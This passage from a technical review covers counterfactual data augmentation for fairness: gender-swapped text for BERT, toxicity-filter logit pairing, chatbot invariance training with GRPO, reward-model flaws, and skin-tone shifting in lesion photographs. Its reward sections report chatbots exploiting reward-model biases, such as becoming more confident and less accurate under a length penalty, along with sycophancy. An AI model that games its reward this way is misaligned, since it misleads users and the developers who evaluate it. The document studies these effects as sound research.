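Görge and colleagues attribute this to one-sided swapping. Replacing men with women adds examples of female carpenters but not of male nurses. They also suspect that 18.7 million tokens (words or parts of words) are too few to override what a model learned from far more text. Removing stereotypes from a small dataset, they suspect, does little if the model has already learned them.

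Size and one-sidedness can't explain all the weak results, because Webster and colleagues' BERT model trained on swapped text also showed no improvement on biographies. Other possible explanations are that fine-tuning restores the bias, the swaps miss proxies for gender, or the tests measure something else.

### Relearning bias from task data

*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned two models on biographies and online comments. One was ordinary BERT, and the other was Webster and colleagues' BERT, already pretrained on swapped text. The study fine-tuned each model once on the original task examples and once with swapped copies added. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

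| Stage with swapped text | Biographies: gap between men and women | Biographies: change after swapping gender | Comments: gap between men and women | Comments: change after swapping gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.5 | 5.1 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Pretraining | 13.2 | 4.7 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.2 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Both | 11.6 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The gap is in true positive rates for biographies and in false positive rates for comments, where a false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier calls toxic. The "change" columns give the average shift in the predicted probability when the gendered words in a test example are swapped.

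Swapping only in pretraining made almost no difference, but swapping the task examples nearly eliminated the model's response to gendered words, with little effect on accuracy. This fits Qian and colleagues' results with FairBERTa.

BERT may have retained the bias all along, rather than losing it and learning it again. Tokpo and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the embeddings of female words such as "she" from those of male words, then applied it to words such as "nurse" and "warrior". The classifier assigned the stereotypical gender to 78% of these words in ordinary BERT and 75% in the swapped version, where 50% would mean no stereotype remained.

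ALBERT, a related model with far fewer parameters, gives better evidence of relearning. Pretraining on swapped text reduced the classifier's accuracy from 83% to 63%, which shows that much of the association had disappeared. Yet after fine-tuning on the original biographies, the gap between men and women was 14.2 points, compared with 13.8 for ordinary ALBERT.

Webster and colleagues nevertheless report that their models resisted relearning gendered associations. The task may explain the difference. Biographies of real nurses strongly encourage a model to associate nursing with women, whereas general examples of sentence similarity probably do so only weakly.

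### Proxies that swapping misses

The biographies also provide evidence of proxies. With swaps at both stages, changing the gendered words moved BERT's prediction by less than one point on average, but the gap between men and women was still 11.6 points. Most of that gap must therefore come from other differences between men's and women's biographies. Given the margins of error, the gap may not have shrunk at all.

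Some of these differences could be proxies, such as the "family law" in Avitan and colleagues' rewritten biography, and others could make one group's biographies harder to classify. The experiment doesn't separate these two kinds. The gap for comments shrank much more, from 11.8 to 3.8 points, perhaps because a short comment contains fewer clues to a person's gender than a biography.

In Webster and colleagues' blank-filling test, swapping reduced the score for gendered nouns by 90% but the score for names by only 9%. Extra dropout, which doesn't target any particular words, reduced the score for names by 79%.

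### Tests that measure something else

A good score on an intrinsic test may mean little if the test doesn't predict what a model does on a task. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked this by deliberately making word embeddings more or less biased. For hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they measured the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test, then used them in a pronoun resolver or a detector of hateful tweets and measured the gaps between groups. If the association test predicted bias on the task, the two measures should have risen and fallen together.

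They did so in only a few cases. For pronoun resolution, one type of embedding showed a moderate correlation and the other showed none. Hate speech detection showed no consistent relationship in either language. Even before the researchers altered the bias, the two types of English embedding led to opposite results. With one type, a detector's hate speech flags were correct 10 points more often for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, while with the other they were correct 4 points less often.

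This study used older embeddings that ignore a word's context, so it did not test StereoSet or BERT directly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that a more complicated model is unlikely to make the relationship more reliable.

Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in the association test as in the task tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronoun resolution but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even embeddings with an association score of zero left a gap of about 10 F1 points on WinoBias.

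*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar problem with an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with an extrinsic measure of bias on a task. The earlier researchers had computed both measures from the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was computed from WinoBias sentences instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the extrinsic measure.

Intrinsic tests also give conflicting results. In Tokpo and colleagues' experiments, one method of adjusting BERT's embeddings reduced the score on an association test from 1.68 to 0.26 but raised the score on a blank-filling test from 1.30 to 1.65. Another method left the association score unchanged and reduced the blank-filling score to 0.51. A developer could therefore call either method a success by choosing which test to use. A literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes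 bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, like WinoBias, can't prove that a model is unbiased, as Meade and colleagues warn. Americans wrote the items, so the tests may miss stereotypes that matter elsewhere. Scores can also vary between training runs of the same model, which makes a change of one or two points hard to interpret. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, published by Blodgett and colleagues in 2021, lists faults in such tests.

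Another problem is that the scoring counts preferences but ignores their strength. A model that assigns a stereotype 1% more probability than its opposite gets the same score as one that assigns it a hundred times as much. A model that strongly favours the stereotype in half of the items and its opposite in the other half gets the ideal score of 50.

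## Toxic-comment filters and chatbots: when the answer should change with the group

In most of the tasks discussed so far, the correct answer stays the same when a person's gender changes, as when a nurse's biography still describes a nurse. Assuming that the answer stays the same is riskier for a toxic-comment filter, because a remark can insult one group and be harmless about another. It is riskier still for a chatbot, which has to work out for each question whether the user's sex or race matters.

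### A filter that treated "gay" as an insult

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity filter that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. The filter had learned from Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Words such as "gay" occur relatively often in toxic comments, so the filter treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

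The team compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the filter knows that a comment names a group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies that name other groups and keeps the original label. The third remedy, counterfactual logit pairing, is a version of the penalty on disagreement within pairs from the first section:

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

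J is the ordinary loss, f(x) is the predicted probability that comment x is toxic, and y is the label. The logit g(x) is the filter's score before it is converted to a probability. E is the average over copies x′ that name a different group. A probability of 98% corresponds to a logit of about 3.9 and 2% to about −3.9, so this pair would add about 7.8λ to the loss. To save computation, the program samples one copy of each comment at a time.

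Garg and colleagues used 35 identity terms in training and kept others for testing. They took short comments from a different forum, swapped the identity terms in them, and measured the average change in the predicted probability. The first three columns of the table show this change in percentage points.

| Treatment | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Harmless comments, new terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
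|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 24.1 | 9.1 | 98% | 2% |
| Blindness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 61% | 61% |
| Augmentation | 12.7 | 15.5 | 8.7 | 82% | 11% |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 14% | 14% |

Augmentation helped surprisingly little with harmless comments, and on a set of artificial harmless sentences it widened the gap from 18.0 to 22.6 points. This may be partly because of the number of terms. One swapped copy of each comment balances the data exactly when there are two groups, but with 35, a copy of a toxic comment about gay people might name any of 34 other groups. Each group therefore receives only a few of these copies, while "gay" still appears in all the originals.

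Blindness made the filter consistent but not correct. Its placeholder took on some of the toxicity of the words it replaced, so "Some people are straight" now scored 61%, above the 50% threshold for toxicity. Blindness also can't hide cues in the rest of the sentence. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where the building reveals the religion.

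Logit pairing did best on these examples, though it barely helped with terms that weren't used in training. None of the remedies affected how well the filter ranked toxic comments above harmless ones overall.

### When swapping the group changes the insult

"That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual. A filter required to score both alike must either let the insult through or block a harmless remark. Requiring equal scores can therefore harm the group the insult targets.

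This happened in their experiment. Among test comments that named a group, the filter with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic ones that the untreated filter had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric, meaning they were toxic because of the particular group they named. The penalised filter correctly classified only 20 comments that the untreated one got wrong, and none of those were asymmetric.

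The team had tried to prevent this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, since most swaps should leave a harmless comment harmless but will remove the insult from a comment that is toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about one group. The restriction made little difference. Swapping the group in a toxic comment still moved the prediction by only 2.9 points, compared with 24.1 in the untreated filter. The penalty had given all the identity terms similar embeddings, so the filter could no longer tell the groups apart, even in toxic comments. The restriction also leaves the penalty in place for some swaps that should change the prediction. For example, a harmless comment that mentions "black power" can become toxic if it mentions "white power" instead.

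In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues chose the copies more selectively. In a hateful comment that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" should preserve the label, but replacing it with "women" should not. They used the language model GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each comment and its copies, and applied the logit-pairing penalty only to copies at least as probable as the original. A comment that repeats a stereotype usually becomes less probable when it names another group, so this rule excludes most of its copies.

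They tested this on posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The last two columns show how much the logit differed between groups on neutral template sentences, where it shouldn't differ. These figures are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment of BERT | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Difference, Gab | Difference, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 78.5 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
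| Identity terms masked | 71.2 | 70.9 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
| Penalty on all copies of harmless posts | 70.0 | 77.6 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| Penalty on probable copies only | 73.3 | 82.0 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Selecting the copies helped on both measures, but GPT-2's probability is only a rough guide to whether the label still holds. When people chose which of two copies better preserved the original comment, they agreed with GPT-2 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rule also works in one direction only. If a comment calls Buddhists terrorists, GPT-2 probably gives the version about Muslims a higher probability, so the program would keep it and push the two scores together. The researchers counted smaller score differences as better even on stereotypical sentences, where a difference could be justified, so their results don't show whether the filter still recognises insults that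 depend on the group.

Ordinary word swaps reduce gender bias in hate speech filters but don't remove it. *Towards Fairer NLP Models* (Sobhani and Delany, 2024) measured this on real, unswapped comments from three datasets. The untreated filters correctly passed inoffensive comments about women less often than those about men, by 8.6, 8.3 and 10.9 percentage points. Adding swapped copies of the training data reduced these gaps to 5.0, 7.5 and 6.8 points. Adding swapped copies of only the comments that a program had identified as being about a man or a woman reduced them to 6.0, 5.3 and 3.2 points, and added about a fifth to the training data instead of nearly doubling it. Some of the copied labels are probably wrong, because a sexist remark about women may not be offensive when it is about men. One of the datasets has 3,383 sexist tweets among about 17,000.

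### Tests that reward treating groups differently

Most fairness tests for language models would not detect that a model had stopped making legitimate distinctions between groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as bias. A model that ignored groups altogether could get a perfect score on those 32.

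Wang and colleagues' own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. The groups should be treated differently in half of each set and the same in the other half. For example, one question is what a clothing shop that bans headwear for its staff might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice. Four of the sets have answers based on facts or law. The answers in the other four depend on values. One of those questions is who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues expect some users to reject those values and leave these sets out.

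The difference awareness score is the share of questions a model gets right among those where groups should be treated differently. Each question has three options, so guessing scores one third on average. Wang and colleagues report that existing methods of reducing bias, such as asking a model to correct its own prejudice, can lower this score.

A model may score low even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that a model may default to equal treatment because it has to find a difference between the groups and decide whether it matters at the same time. Using prompts that separate these steps improved results across ten models and four benchmarks, which suggests that the models already had at least some of the knowledge.

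### Which chatbot answers should differ

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, published by researchers at Meta in October 2026, extends the idea of penalising differences within pairs to full chatbot answers. The researchers collected prompts from four public sources and had a language model write two versions of each, differing only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male. Another language model then checked and labelled each pair, following a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

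| Label | Pairs | Correct behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Answers differ where the attribute matters | Notable female or male film-makers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, the answer has to list different people, the answer concerns a resource that differs between groups, or one version is factually impossible. The message about hot flushes from the first section would be dependent. To label a pair dependent, the labelling model had to state exactly what should differ.

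The researchers acknowledge that these labels involve contestable value judgements. One invariant pair consists of questions about how to help a "white grandma" or a "black grandma" choose a plan from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. After ordinary training, the chatbot recommended "culturally competent" support for the black grandmother and warned of disparities in care for Black seniors. Under the invariant label this counts as a fault, but some families would want to know about the disparities.

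### How training on rewards drives the answers apart

The Meta team first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 prompts that didn't involve people. The resulting chatbot treated groups similarly but wasn't very helpful. The team then made it more helpful with reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This also increased the differences in how the chatbot treated groups.

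Part of the problem was the reward model. Like most reward models, it had learned from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the reward for an answer to prompt x, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Only differences within a prompt matter here. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so rewards for different prompts don't share a common scale.

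The training method, GRPO, avoids this problem by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The chatbot writes 16 of them, and the credit for answer i is

(rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Normalising scores within each prompt removes any advantage that applies equally to every answer, but not a preference for different answers depending on the group. Suppose a reward model gives a plain list 8 and a reassuring paragraph 6 when the prompt mentions a man, but 5 and 7 when it mentions a woman. The averages are 7 for the man and 6 for the woman. Subtracting these gives the list +1 and the paragraph −1 for the man, and the reverse for the woman. The averages are now equal, but the chatbot still learns to give men lists and women reassurance, because each prompt is normalised separately.

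The researchers tested the real reward model for such preferences by scoring identical answers under both versions of each invariant prompt. The average score was about 0.24 higher under the white or male version, but normalisation cancels this advantage. Answers also scored higher under the prompt the chatbot had written them for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Normalisation does not remove this second effect, which rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to the group.

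### Four ways to connect the two prompts

The team tried four training objectives that link the prompts in an invariant pair, which we can call x and x′.

**Response matching** compares the chatbot's answers to the two prompts word by word. Given the same answer so far, it penalises the chatbot for assigning different probabilities to the next word under each prompt, and the penalty grows with the difference. This also penalises harmless differences, such as using "she" for a woman and "he" for a man.

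**Reward symmetrization** scores each answer under both prompts and averages the results:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Here τ is a rule-based swap, similar to those for pronoun resolvers, that rewrites the answer to fit the other prompt. For example, it changes "The female patient should schedule a follow-up" to "The male patient should schedule a follow-up". Averaging the rewards under the two prompts lowers the score of an answer that does well only under its own prompt. But it doesn't penalise a gap between the two rewards, since an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats one that scores 5 under both.

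**Reward expectation matching** compares the average reward for answers to x, called μ, with the average for answers to x′, called μ′. It minimises

½ (μ − μ′)²

Training needs a reward for each answer, so the researchers used calculus to turn this into a correction. The correction added to the ordinary credit of an answer with reward r is

−α (μ − μ′)(r − μ) for an answer to x

+α (μ − μ′)(r − μ′) for an answer to x′

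where α sets its strength. Suppose α is 0.1 and the averages are 8 and 6. An answer to x that scores 10 loses 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and one that scores 6 gains 0.4. For x′ the signs reverse, so answers that score above average gain. The correction therefore narrows the gap from both sides, partly by discouraging the best answers to the favoured prompt. In practice the program estimates the averages without the answer it is correcting, because otherwise that answer would influence its own weight and bias the result.

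This objective is weak because μ and μ′ come from different prompts and so have no common scale. The reward model scores white and male prompts higher, which would create a gap even if the chatbot gave everyone the same answers.

**Transformed reward expectation matching** uses the swap τ to compare both sets of answers under one prompt. It minimises

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

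where E is the average, y is an answer to x and y′ is an answer to x′. If x mentions a woman and x′ a man, the first term compares the answers about the woman with the answers about the man, rewritten to be about a woman. The reward model scores both under the woman's prompt, so any fixed advantage or disadvantage of that prompt cancels. The second term does the same under the man's prompt.

The swap rules skip quotations and code, but they don't distinguish the person in the prompt from other people in the answer. In one of the team's examples, "he" becomes "she" as intended, but the Mr. Smith who receives her email also becomes Ms. Smith.

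### The remedies slowed the growth of bias

The researchers trained one chatbot with each objective for 1,000 steps and compared each with a chatbot trained by ordinary GRPO. One of their tests, DiscrimEval, compares the odds of a "yes" between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They also used the questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmark that require equal treatment. Three language models scored open-ended answers on whether the advice, the tone and the assumed ability of the person would be the same for the other group, and whether the answer avoided unrequested comments about race or gender.

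Ordinary training produced the largest gap on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on the equal-treatment questions and the lowest scores from the judges. All the chatbots reached a similar reward on prompts that didn't involve people, so by this measure the remedies reduced helpfulness little. The judges scored transformed reward expectation matching highest. On the Medicare question it scored 95 out of 100, compared with 47 for ordinary training, and its remaining faults were mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers.

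Response matching did well on the tests with fixed options but much worse on open-ended answers. The chatbot's answers to the two prompts tended to start alike and then diverge. When a white user asked how to save money, the chatbot replied that race made no difference. It told a Black user to seek out Black-led institutions and added a dubious statistic about how much faster Black people who save regularly reach their goals. Reward symmetrization reduced stereotypes, but some remained. A man who asked about mortgages got a plain comparison of fixed and variable rates, while a woman was also told that career interruptions made a fixed rate the safer choice for women.

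The BBQ benchmark, which Görge and colleagues also used, did not distinguish the methods. Even the chatbot with ordinary training scored as less biased than the starting model, although its open-ended answers had got worse in all four respects.

Every remedy slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. Reward expectation matching, for instance, ended with a DiscrimEval gap far larger than the starting model's. In the transformed version, strengthening the correction by doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but also lowered the reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the judges' scores.

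The evidence for the ranking of the four objectives is limited. The experiment used one small chatbot and one reward model. The three judges saw one answer at a time and had to imagine how it would read for the other group. They all gave the same score 81% of the time on invariant pairs, but mostly because nearly all the scores were high. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

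The researchers also tested whether a chatbot could learn to treat groups alike in some cases and differently in others. They trained it on a mixture of prompts and applied two of the remedies, reward symmetrization and the transformed objective, only to invariant pairs. For dependent pairs, the judges' scores fell under ordinary training but stayed near their starting level with either remedy. For agnostic pairs, the remedies scored better than ordinary training whether the judges looked for equal treatment or for appropriate use of the attribute.

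But the separation was incomplete. On questions that require different treatment, the chatbot gave fewer correct answers with the transformed objective than with ordinary training. Garg and colleagues had a similar problem when the penalty they applied to harmless comments also affected toxic ones. The DiscrimEval gap also grew as large with the remedies as without them.

### Teaching reward models to ignore length and jargon

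The Meta team left the reward model unchanged and corrected for its preferences during training. Researchers have also tried to fix the reward model itself with altered copies, mainly to correct flaws unrelated to demographic groups. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such flaws: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features, then compared the choices of reward models and other AI judges with people's choices. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

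Some of these preferences probably came from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model could learn from this to score lists higher regardless of their content.

To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and kept the original preference label. The label should still be correct as long as the feature is a real flaw, because making the worse answer longer or vaguer shouldn't make it the better one.

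Training on these pairs reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with almost no change in overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less, so the training overcorrected. The copied labels may also be wrong for lists, because adding a list to a rejected answer can improve it if people often prefer lists.

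This approach requires the developer to know the flaws in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of training pair:

- An answer with a version that is better or worse in one of these respects, where the better one should win.
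- Two answers attached to an unrelated question, where neither should win.

In the second kind, both answers are useless, so any remaining preference must come from something irrelevant, such as length or style. For these ties, training minimises

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. The value is lowest, at about 0.69, when Δ is zero, and it rises to about 1.13 when Δ is 2. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features.

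Crome raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. It also did better than that method on 21 of 23 tests that change an answer's wording or add irrelevant text without changing its meaning. However, accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell slightly.

### Suppressing one flaw can strengthen another

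A chatbot can still exploit other flaws in a reward model after one has been corrected. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The table compares training with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
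|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before reinforcement learning. The penalty probably discouraged hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" because they add words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have considered the penalty a success.

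Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It can occur when several irrelevant features are correlated with each other and with quality, so that suppressing one makes another more rewarding. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect it, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses four cases with identical results on the fixed set but different starting chatbots. After training, one chatbot has improved, one has improved but picked up another flaw, one has swapped one flaw for another without improving, and one has got worse because the correction went too far.

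The remedy is to use the corrected reward model to train the chatbot or select its answers, then check the results, including features that nobody meant to change. The team recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting chatbots. They reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

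This experiment penalised length directly instead of using altered copies, but the argument applies to both methods. RewardBench is a fixed set of answers, as are the rewritten pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, so good results on them can't rule out substitution. Srivastava and colleagues went further by using Crome to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a chatbot. A GPT-4 judge rated Crome's choice better than an ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%, with the rest tied. But these win rates don't show whether Crome's choices were also more confident or more flattering.

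The Meta team did examine its trained chatbots' answers, and one result resembles substitution. Reward symmetrization reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the chatbot added whole paragraphs about gender that nobody had asked for. The researchers suspect these paragraphs scored well under both prompts, in which case averaging the two rewards would have encouraged them.

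## Changing skin tone in photographs of skin lesions

A program can change a person's gender in text because the main cues are separate words. It can change a patient's skin tone in a close-up photograph of a mole in a similar way. Skin tone shows mainly in the healthy skin around the mole, so the program can outline that area and change its colour by formula. Two teams have trained skin disease classifiers on copies made this way, which shows that rule-based swaps can work outside text. It is less clear that the copies are valid or that they help patients with dark skin.

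### Skin tone as an angle

A camera stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue. Software can convert these into the CIELAB colour system, where L* runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* from green to red, and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines lightness and yellowness:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A light pixel with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an ITA of arctan(20/15), or about 53°. A dark pixel with L* = 35 and the same b* has an ITA of arctan(−15/15), or −45°. By the usual limits, skin is very light above 55°, light down to 41°, intermediate down to 28°, tan down to 10°, brown down to −30° and dark below that.

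Researchers designed these categories for instruments that touch the skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, for example, used a spectrophotometer to take four readings from the back of each patient's hand, avoiding pigmented spots. Dermatologists more often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin that always burns in the sun) to type VI (deeply pigmented skin that never burns). Computer scientists often convert the angle into a Fitzpatrick type, although the angle measures colour and the Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight.

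### Shifting the skin to a target tone

Wei and Chakraborti (2025), in *Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning*, used the angle to make darker copies of photographs from ISIC2019. This public collection has 25,331 images with eight diagnoses, taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that doctors hold against the skin. Their program works in five steps:

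1. **Outline the lesion.** A neural network trained on outlined examples separates the lesion from the skin around it.
2. **Measure the skin.** The program converts the image to CIELAB and computes the ITA.
3. **Choose a target.** It picks a random angle between 10° and 28°, the range that Wei and Chakraborti assign to Fitzpatrick type IV.
4. **Shift the colour.** It changes L* and b* outside the lesion and leaves a* alone.
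5. **Smooth and recombine.** It puts the original lesion back and blurs the boundary to hide the join.

Many combinations of L* and b* give the same angle, so the fourth step needs a way to choose. Suppose the skin has the light pixel's values and the target is 20°. The program can keep b* at 15 and lower L* to about 55, or keep L* at 70 and raise b* to about 55, which would turn the skin bright yellow. It chooses the first because it is closer to the original colour. It then makes one small adjustment to reduce

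(ITA − target)² + λ₁(L* − original L*)² + λ₂(b* − original b*)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for moving away from the original colour. The chosen colour already has the target angle, so the first term is zero and exerts no pull. The adjustment can therefore only move the colour back towards the original.

This may help explain why few of the copies became dark. Wei and Chakraborti report skin types for 10,015 images. The number of type II images fell from 6,619 to 4,076, while type III rose from 3,388 to 5,831. Type IV, the target, rose only from 7 to 104, and no copy reached type V or VI.

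The classifier may also have seen few of the copies. During training, the program replaces an original with its copy with a starting probability of

max(0, 1 − 6p)

where p is the share of the dataset with that skin type. If this means the type of the original image, as the published algorithm suggests, the probability starts at zero for types II and III, which make up over 99% of the images. It rises by 0.05 at a time, and only while the classifier does poorly on that type.

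Wei and Chakraborti compared the tone shift with channel pruning, which removes the parts of a network that best distinguish between groups. The gap in the table is the average difference between groups in true and false positive rates, so a gap of zero would satisfy equalized odds.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap by skin tone | Gap by age | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.7% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
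| Tone shift | 79.3% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Pruning | 73.4% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Both | 80.7% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The tone shift reduced the skin-tone gap and barely affected the other two gaps. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a second comparison, in which the team's full method had an accuracy of 75% and a skin-tone gap of only 0.148. Five competing methods had gaps of 0.161 to 0.171, so the full method's advantage in this comparison is small.

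The test images came from ISIC2019 and were not tone-shifted, but Wei and Chakraborti assigned them to skin types by ITA and had no patient records to confirm that anyone in the "dark" group had dark skin.

### Dark skin or a dark photograph

*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) had already shown why this matters. It compared four published methods for estimating the angle from a photograph, using the 10,015 ISIC18 images, which come from Austria and Australia. The methods differ mainly in how they find healthy skin. One uses a trained network, while another takes eight small patches near the edge of the image and keeps the lightest.

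These two methods disagreed strongly. The network classified most of the images in the patch method's darkest type as type II, and the patch method classified every image in the network's two darkest types as type I.

Part of the problem was that the formula gives the wrong angle when b* is negative, which can happen under bluish light. For example, a bright pixel with L* = 70 and b* = −2 gets an angle of arctan(−10), or −84°, and counts as very dark. A version of arctan that uses the signs of the numerator and denominator separately gives 96°, which is very light. This correction moved about 22% of the images into the lightest type.

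With the correction, both methods classified about 99% of the images as type III skin or lighter. Eight images counted as darker, but after examining them with a dermatologist, Kalb and colleagues concluded that they were dark photographs of fairly light skin. The dataset probably contains no dark skin. Wei and Chakraborti similarly counted seven type IV images in a dataset of the same size, so the gap they narrowed could partly be between well-lit and badly lit photographs.

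The method of estimating skin tone can even reverse the apparent relationship between skin tone and a classifier's accuracy. Kalb and colleagues grouped the same predictions by each method's estimates. Accuracy fell as skin got darker with the network's estimates, but rose with estimates from the corrected patches. With estimates from the original patches, accuracy was lowest for the lightest and darkest skin.

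Better lesion outlines would solve only part of this problem. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (Benčević, Šojo and Galić, 2025) tested the angle on 10,000 computer-generated images with known amounts of melanin, the main skin pigment. Even with perfect outlines, melanin explained only 50% of the variation in the angle. Melanin and lighting conditions together explained 72%. Converting the angle into one of the six Fitzpatrick types gave the right type less than 30% of the time.

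### Keeping the lesion and replacing the background

ChromaSwap, which Attia and Mukherjee (2026) introduced in *CAMEO*, paints over the skin instead of shifting its colour, so it doesn't need to measure the original tone accurately. It is meant to stop a classifier from treating the background as evidence, for example by associating light skin with melanoma.

The program finds the lesion without hand-drawn outlines by computing which pixels contributed most to the answers of a classifier trained on the original photographs. It ignores the upper right corner, where many images show a ruler, and treats the highest-scoring region near the centre as the lesion. It then copies that region unchanged, fills the rest with synthetic skin in one of six tones, and blends the edge. The synthetic skin has slight noise, blur and shading, because a classifier could easily learn to recognise a flat colour.

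The program also checks whether the important pixels move when it adds noise too faint for a person to see. They moved in about a quarter of the 3,000 images tested. For each of these images, the program makes two copies instead of one and chooses their skin tones from the whole range instead of the three tones closest to the original.

Attia and Mukherjee trained classifiers to distinguish melanoma from other lesions in HAM10000, the same photographs that Kalb and colleagues examined. Two classifiers used 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions, and one of them also used ChromaSwap copies of both. The other two used all 6,998 training images, of which only 774 were melanomas, and one of them also used enough melanoma copies to balance the two groups. The table shows their accuracy.

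| Test images | Balanced originals | Balanced, with copies | All originals | All originals, with melanoma copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342 ordinary photographs | 84.8% | 83.6% | 74.3% | 79.5% |
| The same lesions on new backgrounds | 74.5% | 81.5% | not reported | not reported |
| 100 real photographs of darker skin | 64.0% | 66.0% | 82.0% | 63.0% |
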